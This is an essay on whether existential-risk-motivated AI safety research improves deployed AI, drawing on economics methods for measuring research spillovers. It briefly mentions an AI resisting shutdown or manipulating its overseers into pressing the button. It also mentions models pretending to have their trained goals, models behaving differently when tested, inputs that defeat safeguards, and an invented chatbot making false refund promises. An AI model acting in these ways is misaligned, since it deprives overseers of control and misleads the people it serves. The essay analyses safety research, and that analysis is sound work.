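# Does safety research motivated by existential risk improve the AI systems in use today? How transfer can be measured

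## What it means for research on future AI to improve present AI

Research is motivated by existential risk if its researchers or funders say its purpose is to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They worry mostly about future systems that are more capable than those in use today. Supporters of the research often add that it makes present AI safer too. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, made an early version of this argument in a post, saying that some problems, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), matter both now and in the long run.

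For much of the field's history, there was no product for the research to improve. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces organised work on the subject to the 2000s, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded institutes devoted to it. Much of the early work was theory about idealised machines. One result was that a machine with a shutdown button resists shutdown if it gets too little reward for it, and manipulates its overseers into pressing the button if it gets too much. After 2014 more of the work became experimental, and the experiments eventually used the kind of language model that companies sell.

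Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for AI safety research in 21 areas. The foundation wanted to keep AI agents of near-human ability under human control, and to find techniques that would still work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Although these aims concerned future AI, much of the work it asked for used current models. For example, applicants could look for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, or test whether a model merely pretends to have the goals its training rewards. Concern about superintelligence has continued since then. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*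 (2026).

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment research overlaps with research motivated by existential risk, but a company that wants its chatbot to follow instructions has a commercial reason to work on alignment even if it never considers extinction. Alignment also might not be enough to prevent extinction. Critch argues in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020) that alignment usually concerns one AI system and one person or institution, which leaves out the dangers that arise when many systems and institutions interact.

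A deployed system is an AI model together with its filters, monitors and instructions, as users encounter it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, to separate the model from the system. The standing instructions that a company writes for its chatbot contain no parameters, so they are part of the system, not the model. A filter that screens inputs or outputs is also part of the system.

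Measurements of transfer need to distinguish the model from the system built around it, because research can improve the system without changing the model, for example through a better filter. It can also improve the model and leave users no better off if a filter already caught the same failures. Companies keep updating their systems after release, so researchers have to specify which version they mean in any before-and-after comparison.

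### Four links

Transfer occurs when a result of research aimed at future systems makes a deployed system better than it would otherwise have been. That sentence contains four separate claims:

1. Motive: the people who did the research, or paid for it, wanted to prevent extinction or permanent loss of control.
2. Uptake: there is documented use of the result in building, checking or running a deployed system.
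3. Counterfactual: without the research, the uptake would have come later or never. (A counterfactual is what would have happened, and when, without the research in question. Nobody can observe it, so it always takes an estimate.)
4. Net benefit: the system behaves better in actual use, after subtracting what the change costs.

The claim holds only if all four links hold, so it is less likely to be true than it sounds. If each link has a 70% chance of holding and the four are independent, the chance of transfer is about 24%.

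An invented case makes the failures easier to see. A small laboratory worries that a future AI could hide its plans from its overseers, so it builds an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to detect the pattern that goes with false statements. Later, an airline's customer-service chatbot starts promising refunds that the airline does not give, and the firm that runs the chatbot installs the probe. Of the chatbot's million conversations a month, 2,000 contain a false promise, and the probe catches 1,500 of them, so research motivated by existential risk appears to have saved some travellers money.

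Suppose instead that the laboratory's money came from a consumer-protection agency that wanted fewer false answers, and that the researchers added their paragraph about extinction in the last revision. The travellers would benefit just as much, but their benefit would not be evidence about research motivated by existential risk. Real cases are often less clear because motives are mixed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others.

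The word "safety" in a paper is weak evidence that existential risk motivated the research. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) screened about 2,800 papers, kept 383, and found a great deal of work on practical problems of current systems. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where much existential-risk-motivated work appears, so it can't be used to estimate how much of that work exists. Still, the practical work they found shows that a safety technique in a product may well come from ordinary engineering.

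A firm can appear to have adopted research that it does not use. The chatbot firm cites and praises the laboratory's paper on its blog, but it cannot use a probe because it rents its model from another company and has no access to the model's internal states. It installed a text filter with a list of phrases about refunds instead.

In another case, the firm installs the probe, but engineers at a bank were already building the same thing to catch false statements about loans and would have published it two months later. The firm would then have installed the bank's version, so the laboratory can claim only two months of benefit, or 3,000 intercepted promises, rather than the 36,000 that the probe intercepts over two years. If the bank's version had been ready before the chatbot launched, the laboratory could claim no benefit.

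The net benefit depends on false alarms as well as catches. If a false promise costs a traveller $40 on average, and a false alarm costs $5 in waiting for a human agent, the 1,500 catches are worth $60,000 a month. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of the 998,000 harmless conversations, the waiting costs $49,900, and the system is slightly better than before. At 2% the waiting costs $99,800, and the probe does more harm than good. The break-even point is about 1.2%, and a laboratory test on a few hundred tidy examples could easily fail to show whether the probe is above or below it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar general gap for AI capabilities, where results in tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

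The links are not fully independent, and two of them conflict. Companies are quickest to adopt results they badly want, which they would probably have produced themselves. Critch gave research areas openly subjective scores for neglect. Robustness to changed conditions got 3 out of 10 for 2020, because companies need robust systems in order to sell them and so have every incentive to work on it. The mathematical study of idealised agents got 8 out of 10. If it ever improved a product, hardly anyone else could claim the credit, but its path to a product is also much longer. Good evidence of transfer would have to be a result that was useful enough for a company to adopt and that nobody else had been about to produce.

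### What is easily mistaken for transfer

A researcher who trained on a grant for existential safety may later do excellent work on a product team or improve a company's products as a board member. These effects come from the person's skill and judgement, and they may even be larger than the effects of any paper. But they should be counted separately from the effects of the research, since the same person might have learned the same skills on another grant.

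Safety research can also make models more capable. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more closely makes it more useful, and users may call the model "better" although it is no less dangerous. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly, is the best-known disputed case. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note to potential grantees, Christiano asked for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. A test of transfer needs a similar standard, or any gain in capability will be counted as a gain in safety.

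Transfer means that research on future risks improves present AI, but it can be confused with benefits in the other direction. In 2022 Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that work on present applications would yield tools for higher stakes later. Safe self-driving cars, for instance, require better methods for robustness and for detecting anomalies. That may well be right, but the benefit he describes runs from present products to future risks. Supporters who point to an overlap of topics, as the Future of Life Institute did with interpretability, do not show which field benefits the other. The overlap makes transfer possible in principle, but it makes it equally possible that existential safety has been relying on ordinary product research.

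### Who has a stake in the answer

Whether research on future AI improves present AI affects who should be willing to pay for it. A foundation already convinced of the danger needs no side benefits, and Christiano's note even set "short-term problems" aside as outside the purpose of the money. A government agency whose members disagree about extinction has more reason to value such benefits, because they reach present users whether or not the danger is real. That gives applicants a reason to overstate them. Open Philanthropy, however, acknowledged in 2025 that real-world applications of interpretability had so far been limited, and it marked research on such applications as one of its favourite topics.

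Companies have to explain their safety spending to shareholders as well as to the public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written that it came to worry about safety because it expected very rapid progress in AI. But in the reading of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an everyday matter. If transfer is large, a company can defend alignment research to shareholders as a way of making a better product. If it is small, the research is a cost the company bears for everyone else's benefit, and competition will tend to reduce spending on it.

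Critics who want more work on present harms suspect that talk of extinction diverts attention and money. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and warns of neglecting nearer dangers such as disinformation, surveillance and military misuse. Many AI researchers have similar priorities. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports an international University College London survey that asked what worried respondents most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Because the question asked only for the greatest worry, respondents who gave other answers may still take existential risk seriously.

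Evidence of transfer would weaken the critics' complaint but not fully answer it. They could still fairly ask what the same money would have achieved if researchers had spent it directly on countering disinformation. This counterfactual is more demanding than the one in the four links, because research could improve present systems a little and still be a poor way to improve them.

Some safety researchers have the opposite worry, that transfer is real and harmful. A chatbot that ignores instructions or insults customers is bad for business, and fixing it leads investors to put more money into building the powerful systems that the research was supposed to guard against. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a practitioner's note in favour of work that serves both capabilities and alignment, lists the potential to enable product launches as an advantage of such work, but this is what these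 researchers fear. A common reply is that companies would have fixed such defects soon anyway, so the research did little to speed anything up. If so, the research also deserves little credit for the improvement, because when a result makes a product both safer and easier to sell, the credit and the blame both depend on what would have happened without it.

### Research that never transfers

Safety research can be worth doing even if it never improves a present AI system, because it can still help prevent a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that research can prepare tools before a crisis creates demand for them and lower the cost of safety features. Critch argues that legislators rarely demand what looks technically impossible, so a published method makes it harder for companies to reject a future rule as unworkable, even if no company uses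 the method.

A technique's success in present products is also weak evidence that it will achieve its original aim. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. Open Philanthropy expects many current techniques to fail on stronger systems, for example once an AI can reliably tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. It therefore offered part of its funding for theory and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which might produce nothing a product team could use for years.

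## Following knowledge through citations

Uptake is the easiest of the four links to look for, because people who use a result sometimes write down where they got it. Economists have long used such records, most often patents, to study knowledge spillovers, the benefits that others gain from research without paying its full cost.

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Jaffe (1998) explains in *Patents, Patent Citations, and the Dynamics of Technological Change* that a patent also lists the inventors' addresses, the organisation that owns it, a technology class, and citations to earlier patents and publications. Jaffe and his colleagues were then building a database of about 3 million US patents, with citations from 1977 onwards, so that researchers could trace who built on whose work, where, and how many years later.

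There is good reason to think that some patent citations record a flow of knowledge. US applicants must disclose the earlier work they know to be relevant and can lose the patent if they don't, so an inventor who learned from an earlier invention has a strong incentive to cite it. But citations serve a legal purpose, which is to distinguish what is new from what already existed, and a lawyer or patent examiner can cite an earlier invention that the inventor had never heard of.

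### The matched comparison

In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) looked for evidence of knowledge flows in where patent citations come from. If inventors learn from each other by talking and changing jobs, they should learn more from people nearby, and a disproportionate share of a patent's citations should come from its own area. But industries also cluster. A microchip patent from Silicon Valley will collect many local citations even if nobody there ever speaks to a neighbour, because so many chip companies are there.

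Their method deals with this in four steps:

1. Choose a set of originating patents.
2. Find the later patents that cite them. Leave out those owned by the same organisation, since a company that builds on its own work has not produced a spillover.
3. For each citing patent, pick a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that does not cite the originating patent.
4. Compare how often the citing patents and the controls come from the same place as the originating patent.

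The rate among the controls estimates the share of citations that would be local if industry location were the only factor. The method attributes any excess to local knowledge.

In an invented example, an optics firm in Rochester, New York, patents a coating for lenses. Over the next decade, other organisations take out 100 patents that cite it, 12 of them from Rochester. One of the 12 is for a scratch-resistant spectacle lens and dates from March 1990. Its control is drawn at random from optics patents of about the same date that do not cite the coating, and is for a telescope mount from Tucson. Of the 100 controls, one for each citing patent, 4 come from Rochester. The local optics industry therefore explains about 4 of the 12 local citations, and the other 8 count as knowledge that spread within the city.

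Jaffe writes that about 6% of citations in the real data came from the same metropolitan area, compared with about 1% expected from the location of inventors alone. The researchers also found more citations than expected within states and within the United States. Jaffe nevertheless called the effects "rather modest", which seems right, since 94% of the citations came from somewhere else. The 1993 paper also reported that the local advantage faded very slowly, and that more basic inventions did not seem to spread faster than others.

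### How close the controls should be

The result depends on whether the controls come from the same industry as the citing patents. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the technology classes were too coarse to ensure this. In the Rochester example, "optics" includes both telescope mounts and lens coatings. If Rochester has many coating firms and hardly any telescope makers, controls that include telescope mounts understate how many local patents to expect. With controls drawn only from lens coatings, perhaps 11 of the 100 would come from Rochester. The excess would shrink from 8 patents to 1, which could easily be chance.

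Thompson and Fox-Kean repeated the test on a subset of patents with a finer classification. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the effects disappeared at the metropolitan and state levels but remained at the country level. This seriously weakens the original interpretation, because chance conversations and job changes happen mostly within a city.

Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), who wrote the original study, replied in the same issue of the journal, welcoming the new work and congratulating the pair on their careful data collection. The dispute continued. Finer matching is not always better, because it can hide a real effect. Suppose the coating firms are in Rochester because their founders learned the trade at the company with the original patent. Their patents are then partly a product of the spillover, and using them as controls subtracts the effect that the test is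 trying to measure. Since a coarse class can create a false effect, a careful researcher would report results for both coarse and narrow classes.

Later tests have had mixed results. Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2011), in *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, used actual distances instead of state and city boundaries, and found solid evidence of localisation even with finer controls. A working paper from Florida International University, summarised by SSTI, avoided the need to choose a technology class by comparing citations within the same patent, with those added by examiners as a benchmark for those added by inventors. It also reported local spillovers. However, Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017), in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, examined citations that were unlikely to reflect any flow of knowledge from the cited invention to the citing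 one. They concluded that knowledge may well spread locally, but that patent citations probably don't capture it.

Comparing AI safety papers with other papers raises the same problem of choosing controls. Papers drawn from machine learning in general would differ from safety papers in too many ways to be good controls, while papers on exactly the same narrow topic might exist only because safety researchers started work on it.

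### Asking the inventors

Matched comparisons can show that citations follow a pattern, but not whether a particular inventor learned anything. For *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty therefore asked the inventors themselves. A research manager who would not let them talk to his scientists gave them the idea when he pointed out that he couldn't stop them from writing to the addresses printed on the patents.

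The researchers asked each inventor about three earlier patents. The inventor's own patent cited two of them. The third was a placebo, an uncited patent from the same class and year, but the questionnaire described all three as cited. The placebo guards against inventors who politely claim to know everything on the list. The researchers received 166 full or partial responses from citing inventors and another 214 from inventors whose patents others had cited.

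The placebo worked well, as more than 80% of respondents rated their familiarity with it as low as possible. For the patents they had actually cited, 28% of the answers showed high familiarity, but just under half were still at the low end of the scale.

The answers about timing are more damaging. In about 38% of the answers, the inventor reported learning of the cited invention before or during their own work. In another third, the inventor learned of it after the work was essentially complete, too late for it to have helped. In a little under a third, the inventor had not known of it until the survey arrived. Only about 18% reported direct communication with the other inventor or a presentation or demonstration, and a further 18% had heard of the invention by word of mouth or had read the patent.

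Jaffe and colleagues concluded that about a quarter of the answers indicated a fairly clear spillover, about half indicated none, and the rest were uncertain. Even this may slightly overstate the spillovers. About 60% of respondents named a specific benefit from the cited invention, but only 38% had learned of it in time. If the same people answered both questions, a fair number credited an invention they discovered after finishing their own.

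Citations can still be useful in large numbers. The researchers combined the answers into a spillover score, and real citations scored clearly higher than placebos. Even if half of all citations are empty, comparing two large groups of patents can show which group others learned more from, as long as empty citations are about equally common in both. A single citation is much weaker evidence. The chatbot firm, for example, cited a paper on a probe it could not use.

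### Flows that leave no citation

The inventor survey found citations that did not reflect a transfer of knowledge. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) also looked for the opposite error, knowledge that is transferred but not cited. They used a 1994 survey in which managers of industrial laboratories estimated the share of their projects that used public research, meaning research from universities, government laboratories and similar institutions. They matched 676 of these laboratories to their patents, using inventors' home addresses to work out which laboratory each patent came from.

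Managers who valued consulting, contract research and joint projects with academics reported using more public research, but their laboratories did not cite more of it. Laboratories that spent more on basic research, which seldom produces anything to patent, also reported using more public research without citing more of it. Citations also missed public research that helped a laboratory finish a project it had already begun. A patent describes the product and often leaves out the methods used to make it.

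Nearly a quarter of the laboratories that reported using public research in the full survey had no patents, and therefore no citations to show that use.

Other factors affected the number of citations with no sign that the laboratory had learned more or less. Some companies cite a lot, often to make their patents harder to challenge in court. Laboratories one standard deviation above average in their general tendency to cite made about 70% more references to public research outside the patent literature, but their managers did not report using more of it. Laboratories that relied on secrecy made fewer such references. Those with many PhD scientists made more than their reported use would predict, perhaps because academic training teaches people to cite generously.

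On balance, Roach and Cohen thought omissions were the bigger problem. They modelled how well the laboratories innovated, using two predictors. One was the share of patents that cited public research, and the other was the part of the managers' reported use of that research that citations did not predict. The two had roughly equal effects, so citations alone could understate the influence of public research "perhaps by half". This is a rough figure from what they called an illustrative model. The model also measured innovation by counting patents and the citations they received, which probably makes citations look more informative than they are.

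They also found that references to papers, conference proceedings and books were a better guide to the use of public research than references to other patents. When managers reported one standard deviation more use of public research, references to these publications rose by about 21% and references to patents by about 8%. One likely reason is that university researchers mostly publish papers. Another is that examiners add more than 40% of the references to patents but fewer than 10% of the others. However, removing the examiners' additions did not improve the results for references to patents, so that can't be the whole explanation.

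The omissions probably matter even more for AI safety. A safety researcher who advises a company for a month, or takes a job there, can bring in a result without a citation. A count of citations to AI safety papers would miss this transfer, and would also include references that a company's scientists added out of courtesy.

### Whether the purpose of research predicts its use

Medical research offers a large test of whether work with a practical aim finds more practical use. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, traced 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. According to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology news release, *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents*, about 35% of disease-oriented grants "led to patents", compared with 30% of the others.

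Li and colleagues counted a grant as linked to a patent if a paper acknowledging the grant appeared within about five years and at least one private-sector patent later cited that paper. "Led to" is too strong a description of this link, because the grant did not have to produce an invention and the company did not have to depend on the paper. While 31% of the grants had such a link, only 8.4% produced patents themselves. About 5% were linked to a patent on a marketed drug.

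The looser measure has weaknesses, but the stricter one misses nearly all the projects that the looser one finds. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved 2010–2019* identified 145,441 NIH projects behind published research on 313 drugs or their biological targets, but only 120 of those projects had patents connected to the drugs.

The 35% and 30% figures come from a graph that follows grants as they age. Li and colleagues also published a breakdown of all the grants together, which can be used to calculate the rates below. The last column gives their estimate of a grant's odds of getting its first link to a private-sector patent in a given year, relative to other grants, after adjusting for factors such as budget, year, institute and the investigator's career stage.

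| Type of grant | Cited by a private patent | Other grants | Adjusted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions a disease | 31.5% | 30.0% | 1.16 |
| Abstract concerns humans | 28.1% | 33.3% | 0.99 |
| NIH asked for the research | 19.5% | 34.3% | 0.84 |

The first two columns of figures mix old grants, which had decades to collect citations, with recent ones, so the adjusted odds are the fairer comparison. They show a small advantage for disease research and no difference for research on humans.

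The bottom row is more surprising, because research that the NIH requests on a particular problem is more likely to be applied research, yet these grants were less likely to acquire a link. The accompanying text describes this difference as statistically insignificant, but the published estimate is more than ten standard errors from no effect. The NIH may well request research on problems that companies neglect, in which case we should expect fewer patents. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals solicited AI safety research in much the same way.

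This suggests that a funder's practical aim does little to predict whether companies will later cite the work, which is mildly encouraging for transfer. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because software inferred each grant's aim from words in its abstract. A biologist who studies yeast in the hope of curing cancer counts as basic if the abstract never mentions a disease. The measure therefore captures topic, while existential-risk-motivated research is defined by motive. Every grant also came from a health agency, so even the most basic ones were meant to serve medicine eventually. Research on preventing human extinction is further from the purpose of a customer-service chatbot than yeast genetics is from that of a drug.

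Patents are also a poor record of some kinds of benefit. Li and colleagues excluded grants from the NIH's nursing and minority health institutes because they found no private patents citing the resulting papers. Better nursing can help patients a great deal without anyone patenting it, and the same could be true of a better way to test a chatbot before release.

Even a perfect record of who used which research would not show what would have happened without it. To address this, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) goes beyond citations and uses the NIH's funding rules, which sometimes give a field a windfall.

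## Estimating what research caused

Economists estimate what would have happened without a piece of research by comparing firms or fields that had access to more research with similar ones that had access to less. They attribute the difference in results to the research, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how similar the groups otherwise are.

An older approach adds up the costs and benefits of a single invention. In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, Griliches (1998) recalls doing this for hybrid corn in the 1950s. He estimated that consumers' gains from higher yields were worth about seven times the cost of the research. The result became famous as a 700% return, but the yearly return was about 40%, and Griliches admits that he did little to correct the record.

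Case studies like this usually start from a success. Griliches discusses one exception, in which the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues studied 17 manufacturing innovations and also counted the spending of firms that had tried something similar and failed. The median return to society was still 56% a year, compared with 25% for the innovating firm. A study of AI safety that began with the techniques companies adopted would need the same correction, because most of the money may have gone to research that nobody used.

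### The pool of borrowed research

Statistical studies can avoid picking winners by starting from what firms spent, whether or not it led to anything. In the approach that Griliches developed, a firm's output depends on its own research and on a pool of other firms' research that it can draw on. A simple version is:

log Y_i = a + b log X_i + c log R_i + d log S_i

Here Y_i is firm i's output, X_i is its ordinary inputs such as labour and machines, R_i is the research it has accumulated, and S_i is the pool. The number of interest is d. If d is 0.1, a firm with a 10% larger pool produces about 1% more from the same inputs and in-house research.

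A firm can't learn equally from everyone, so the pool gives more weight to research that is closer to the firm's own work:

S_i = Σ_j w_ij R_j

The sum runs over all the other firms, and w_ij is the share of firm j's research that firm i can use. Nobody observes these shares, so researchers approximate them. Some early studies based them on how much industries bought from each other. Griliches objected that this confuses benefiting from a better product with learning from the research behind it. A bank that buys a better computer for the same price benefits from the computer maker's research but doesn't learn anything from it. Camera makers and scientific instrument makers may buy little from each other and still learn a great deal from each other's work.

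A firm can improve its AI product by renting a safer model, or its engineers can read a safety paper and build their own filter. Both could count as transfer, but a study that counts only borrowed ideas would miss improvements that firms buy.

Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, looked for borrowed ideas. His measure of closeness treats two firms as close if they take out patents in the same technology classes. If p_ic is the number of patents that firm i has in class c, then:

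w_ij = Σ_c p_ic p_jc / (√Σ_c p_ic² × √Σ_c p_jc²)

The result is 1 if the two firms divide their patents among the classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no class in common. The total number of patents makes no difference.

Suppose the optics firm in Rochester has 30 patents in coatings, 40 in lenses and none in light sensors. A telescope maker in Tucson has none in coatings, 30 in lenses and 40 in sensors. Lenses are the only class they share, so the top of the fraction is 40 × 30 = 1,200. The square root of 30² + 40² is 50 for each firm, so the bottom is 50 × 50 = 2,500. Their closeness is 1,200 / 2,500 = 0.48. If the Tucson firm has accumulated $100 million of research, it adds $48 million to Rochester's pool. A Boston firm with $200 million of research and patents only in sensors adds nothing.

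This measure depends on how the patent office draws its classes, as the matched comparisons of citations did. If coatings and lenses were a single class, the closeness of Rochester and Tucson would rise from 0.48 to 0.6, even though neither firm had changed. The measure is also symmetric, which implies that a beginner and a leader in the same field can teach each other the same amount. A big firm's budget can exaggerate how much other firms benefit from its research. Griliches gives the example of a small computer firm, which probably benefits from some of IBM's research, but far less than IBM's total spending would suggest.

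Jaffe found that a firm's research was more productive when other firms working on similar technologies did more research. However, those other firms' research lowered the profits and market value of firms that did little research themselves. This may be because a firm needs its own researchers to use other people's ideas, and without them it faces stronger competitors without benefiting from their research.

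### Shared opportunities

The value of d can be positive even if firms did not learn from each other. Suppose chemists discover a cheap new glass that makes lenses easier to improve. Rochester and Tucson both spend more on research and produce more. In the data, Rochester's output then rises along with Tucson's research, which makes d positive.

Economists call this the reflection problem, because it is like watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which one causes the movement. Tucson could be influencing Rochester, Rochester could be influencing Tucson, or the new glass could be influencing both. Adding more firms doesn't help if they all use the new glass.

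Timing gives a partial check on whether one firm's research caused another's success. Ideas take time to spread and to turn into products, so Griliches distrusted studies that found benefits from outside activity in the same year. He thought these correlations mostly reflected booms and recessions. But a delay between the research and the success doesn't rule out a common cause, because an opportunity can last for many years.

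Common causes are a severe problem for these estimates in AI. As language models improved, both safety researchers and product teams had better models to work with. The number of safety papers and the quality of chatbots could therefore have risen together even if no research transferred to the products. Measuring how similar the papers are to the products would not solve this, because people who work on similar things are the most likely to be influenced by a common cause.

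Griliches also worried that published estimates agreed because researchers and journals filtered out disappointing results. He still believed that spillovers were real and possibly quite large, partly because he knew many of the people who had done the work.

### Knowledge gained and business lost

Jaffe's result on profits points to another difficulty. Other firms' research can help a firm by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. A study that measures only the net effect could find none even when both effects are large.

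*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by calculating two pools of other firms' research for each firm. The first weights that research by how close the firms are in technology, much as Jaffe did. The second weights it by how far they sell the same kinds of goods. This works because firms that are close in one way are often not close in the other. Rochester sells spectacle lenses and Tucson sells telescopes, so Rochester can learn from Tucson's research without losing customers to it. Rochester may learn nothing from the research of a Buffalo firm that moulds spectacle lenses from plastic, but it can lose customers if that research improves the firm's lenses.

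Bloom and colleagues dealt with the reflection problem by using changes in US federal and state tax incentives for research. If Arizona introduces a tax credit, research becomes cheaper in Tucson for a reason unrelated to a new kind of glass. If Rochester then becomes more productive, a spillover is a much more plausible explanation. The method still assumes that states don't introduce tax credits just when their industries have new opportunities.

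The separation matters because private and social returns differ. The private return is what the firm that paid for the research earns from it. The social return also includes gains to others and excludes profits that moved from one firm to another. Say Rochester spends an extra $1 million on research and earns an extra $200,000 a year, including $60,000 from customers it took from Buffalo. Tucson and others use the new ideas to earn $300,000 a year. The private return is 20%, and the social return is 44% (($200,000 − $60,000 + $300,000) / $1 million).

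In the real data, knowledge gains outweighed lost business, and Bloom and colleagues put the social return at at least twice the private return. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018). They found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns on additional research had risen from about 3 to about 4.

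These are averages for research by US firms, most of it commercial. They suggest that research in general benefits people who didn't pay for it, but the benefit can vary a lot between fields. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns for small firms, because these worked more in technological niches where few others could use their results. Early AI safety researchers also worked in such a niche, the theory of idealised machines.

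The study would be hard to repeat for AI safety. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they don't publish consistent figures for safety spending. A research tax credit makes both capabilities work and safety work cheaper, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Sales and market value are also poor measures of the result. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may protect the public but lose the company some customers, which the study would count as a loss.

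### Windfalls from the funding rules of the NIH

Research grants raise the reflection problem in another form, because a sensible funder gives more money to fields that look promising. The cancer drug Gleevec, for example, drew on decades of publicly funded research, including work on cell signalling (how cells pass messages). Its success could have led both the NIH and drug companies to spend more on cell signalling in cancer. Patents in the field would then have risen after NIH spending did, even if that spending had no effect.

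Azoulay and colleagues got around this by identifying funding that a field received more or less by luck. The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. The institutes pay for research, but separate committees judge its scientific merit. Each committee covers a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, and reviews applications on many diseases. Azoulay and colleagues defined a field as one institute combined with one committee in one year, for example cancer and cell signalling in 1995.

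Money reaches a field in three steps:

1. A committee gives each application a score for quality and ranks it against the other applications that the committee reviewed.
2. An institute collects the applications on its disease from all the committees and puts them in order of these ranks.
3. The institute pays for applications from the top of the list down until its budget runs out.

An institute therefore can't easily favour a fashionable topic. For example, before the cancer institute can fund the twentieth-ranked application on cell signalling, it must fund its better-ranked applications from every other committee.

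The order of applications near the cutoff is partly due to chance. In an example adapted from the study, with invented ranks, the cancer institute has ten applications near the cutoff, five from each of two committees. Each application is for $2 million, and the institute can fund five.

| Committee | Ranks near the cutoff | Average rank | Grants paid | Windfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell signalling | 11, 12, 17, 18, 19 | 15.4 | 2 | −$1 million |
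| Tumour physiology | 13, 14, 15, 17, 18 | 15.4 | 3 | +$1 million |

The two fields have the same number of applications near the cutoff and the same average rank. If chance decided, half of these applications would succeed in each field on average, which is 2.5 grants or $5 million. But the grants go to the five best-ranked applications, 11 to 15, so tumour physiology gets $6 million and cell signalling gets $4 million. A field's windfall is the amount it gets minus the amount it would get on average by chance.

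In the real data, Azoulay and colleagues used the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. They compared fields with similar numbers of applications in this range, and adjusted for the applications' scores and ranks. They also checked whether windfalls looked random. A field's windfall in one year did not predict its windfall the next year, or how much money it received for applications far from the cutoff. Among applications that narrowly won funding, a better rank was not associated with significantly more papers or patents.

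The researchers then connected the money to patents through published papers, as Li and colleagues did. A patent could concern any disease and could come many years after the funding. The sample contained 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005, in 14,085 fields, and over 230,000 private-sector patents. If a patent was linked to several fields, each field got an equal fraction of it.

These links still can't show whether a company would have made the discovery with its own money. Public money might replace private money, which economists call crowding out. Azoulay and colleagues therefore also counted all private patents that cited papers on similar subjects, whether or not the NIH had funded those papers. If public money only replaced private money, this total would not rise when NIH funding increased.

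The table gives the number of additional private-sector patents for each extra $10 million. The ordinary comparison adjusts for differences between fields, but not for changes in how promising a field is. The windfalls are used to account for those changes.

| Patents counted | Ordinary comparison | Using windfalls | Standard error (windfalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite NIH-funded papers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
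| All on related subjects | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Related, mainly the funded disease | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Related, mainly other diseases | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Related, for drugs in late trials or on sale | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The main estimate is 2.7 additional patents, or about one for every two or three grants. (An earlier draft by Azoulay and colleagues gave 2.3.) The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95% range from roughly zero to 5.3, so it just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The ordinary comparison also gives a positive estimate and is more precise, but it is more susceptible to the reflection problem.

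The rows on diseases are the most relevant to transfer because they concern research funded for one purpose and used for another. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that more than half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one funded. For example, they suggest that a cancer grant to study cell division in frog embryos might also help someone working on ageing. The exact share is uncertain because the two estimates add up to 3.6, more than the total of 2.7. But a study that looked only at the funded disease would clearly have missed many of the patents.

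Using windfalls roughly halves the estimate for the funded disease and hardly changes the one for other diseases. One would expect this if the NIH and companies were responding to the same opportunities within a disease, but the standard errors are too large to be sure.

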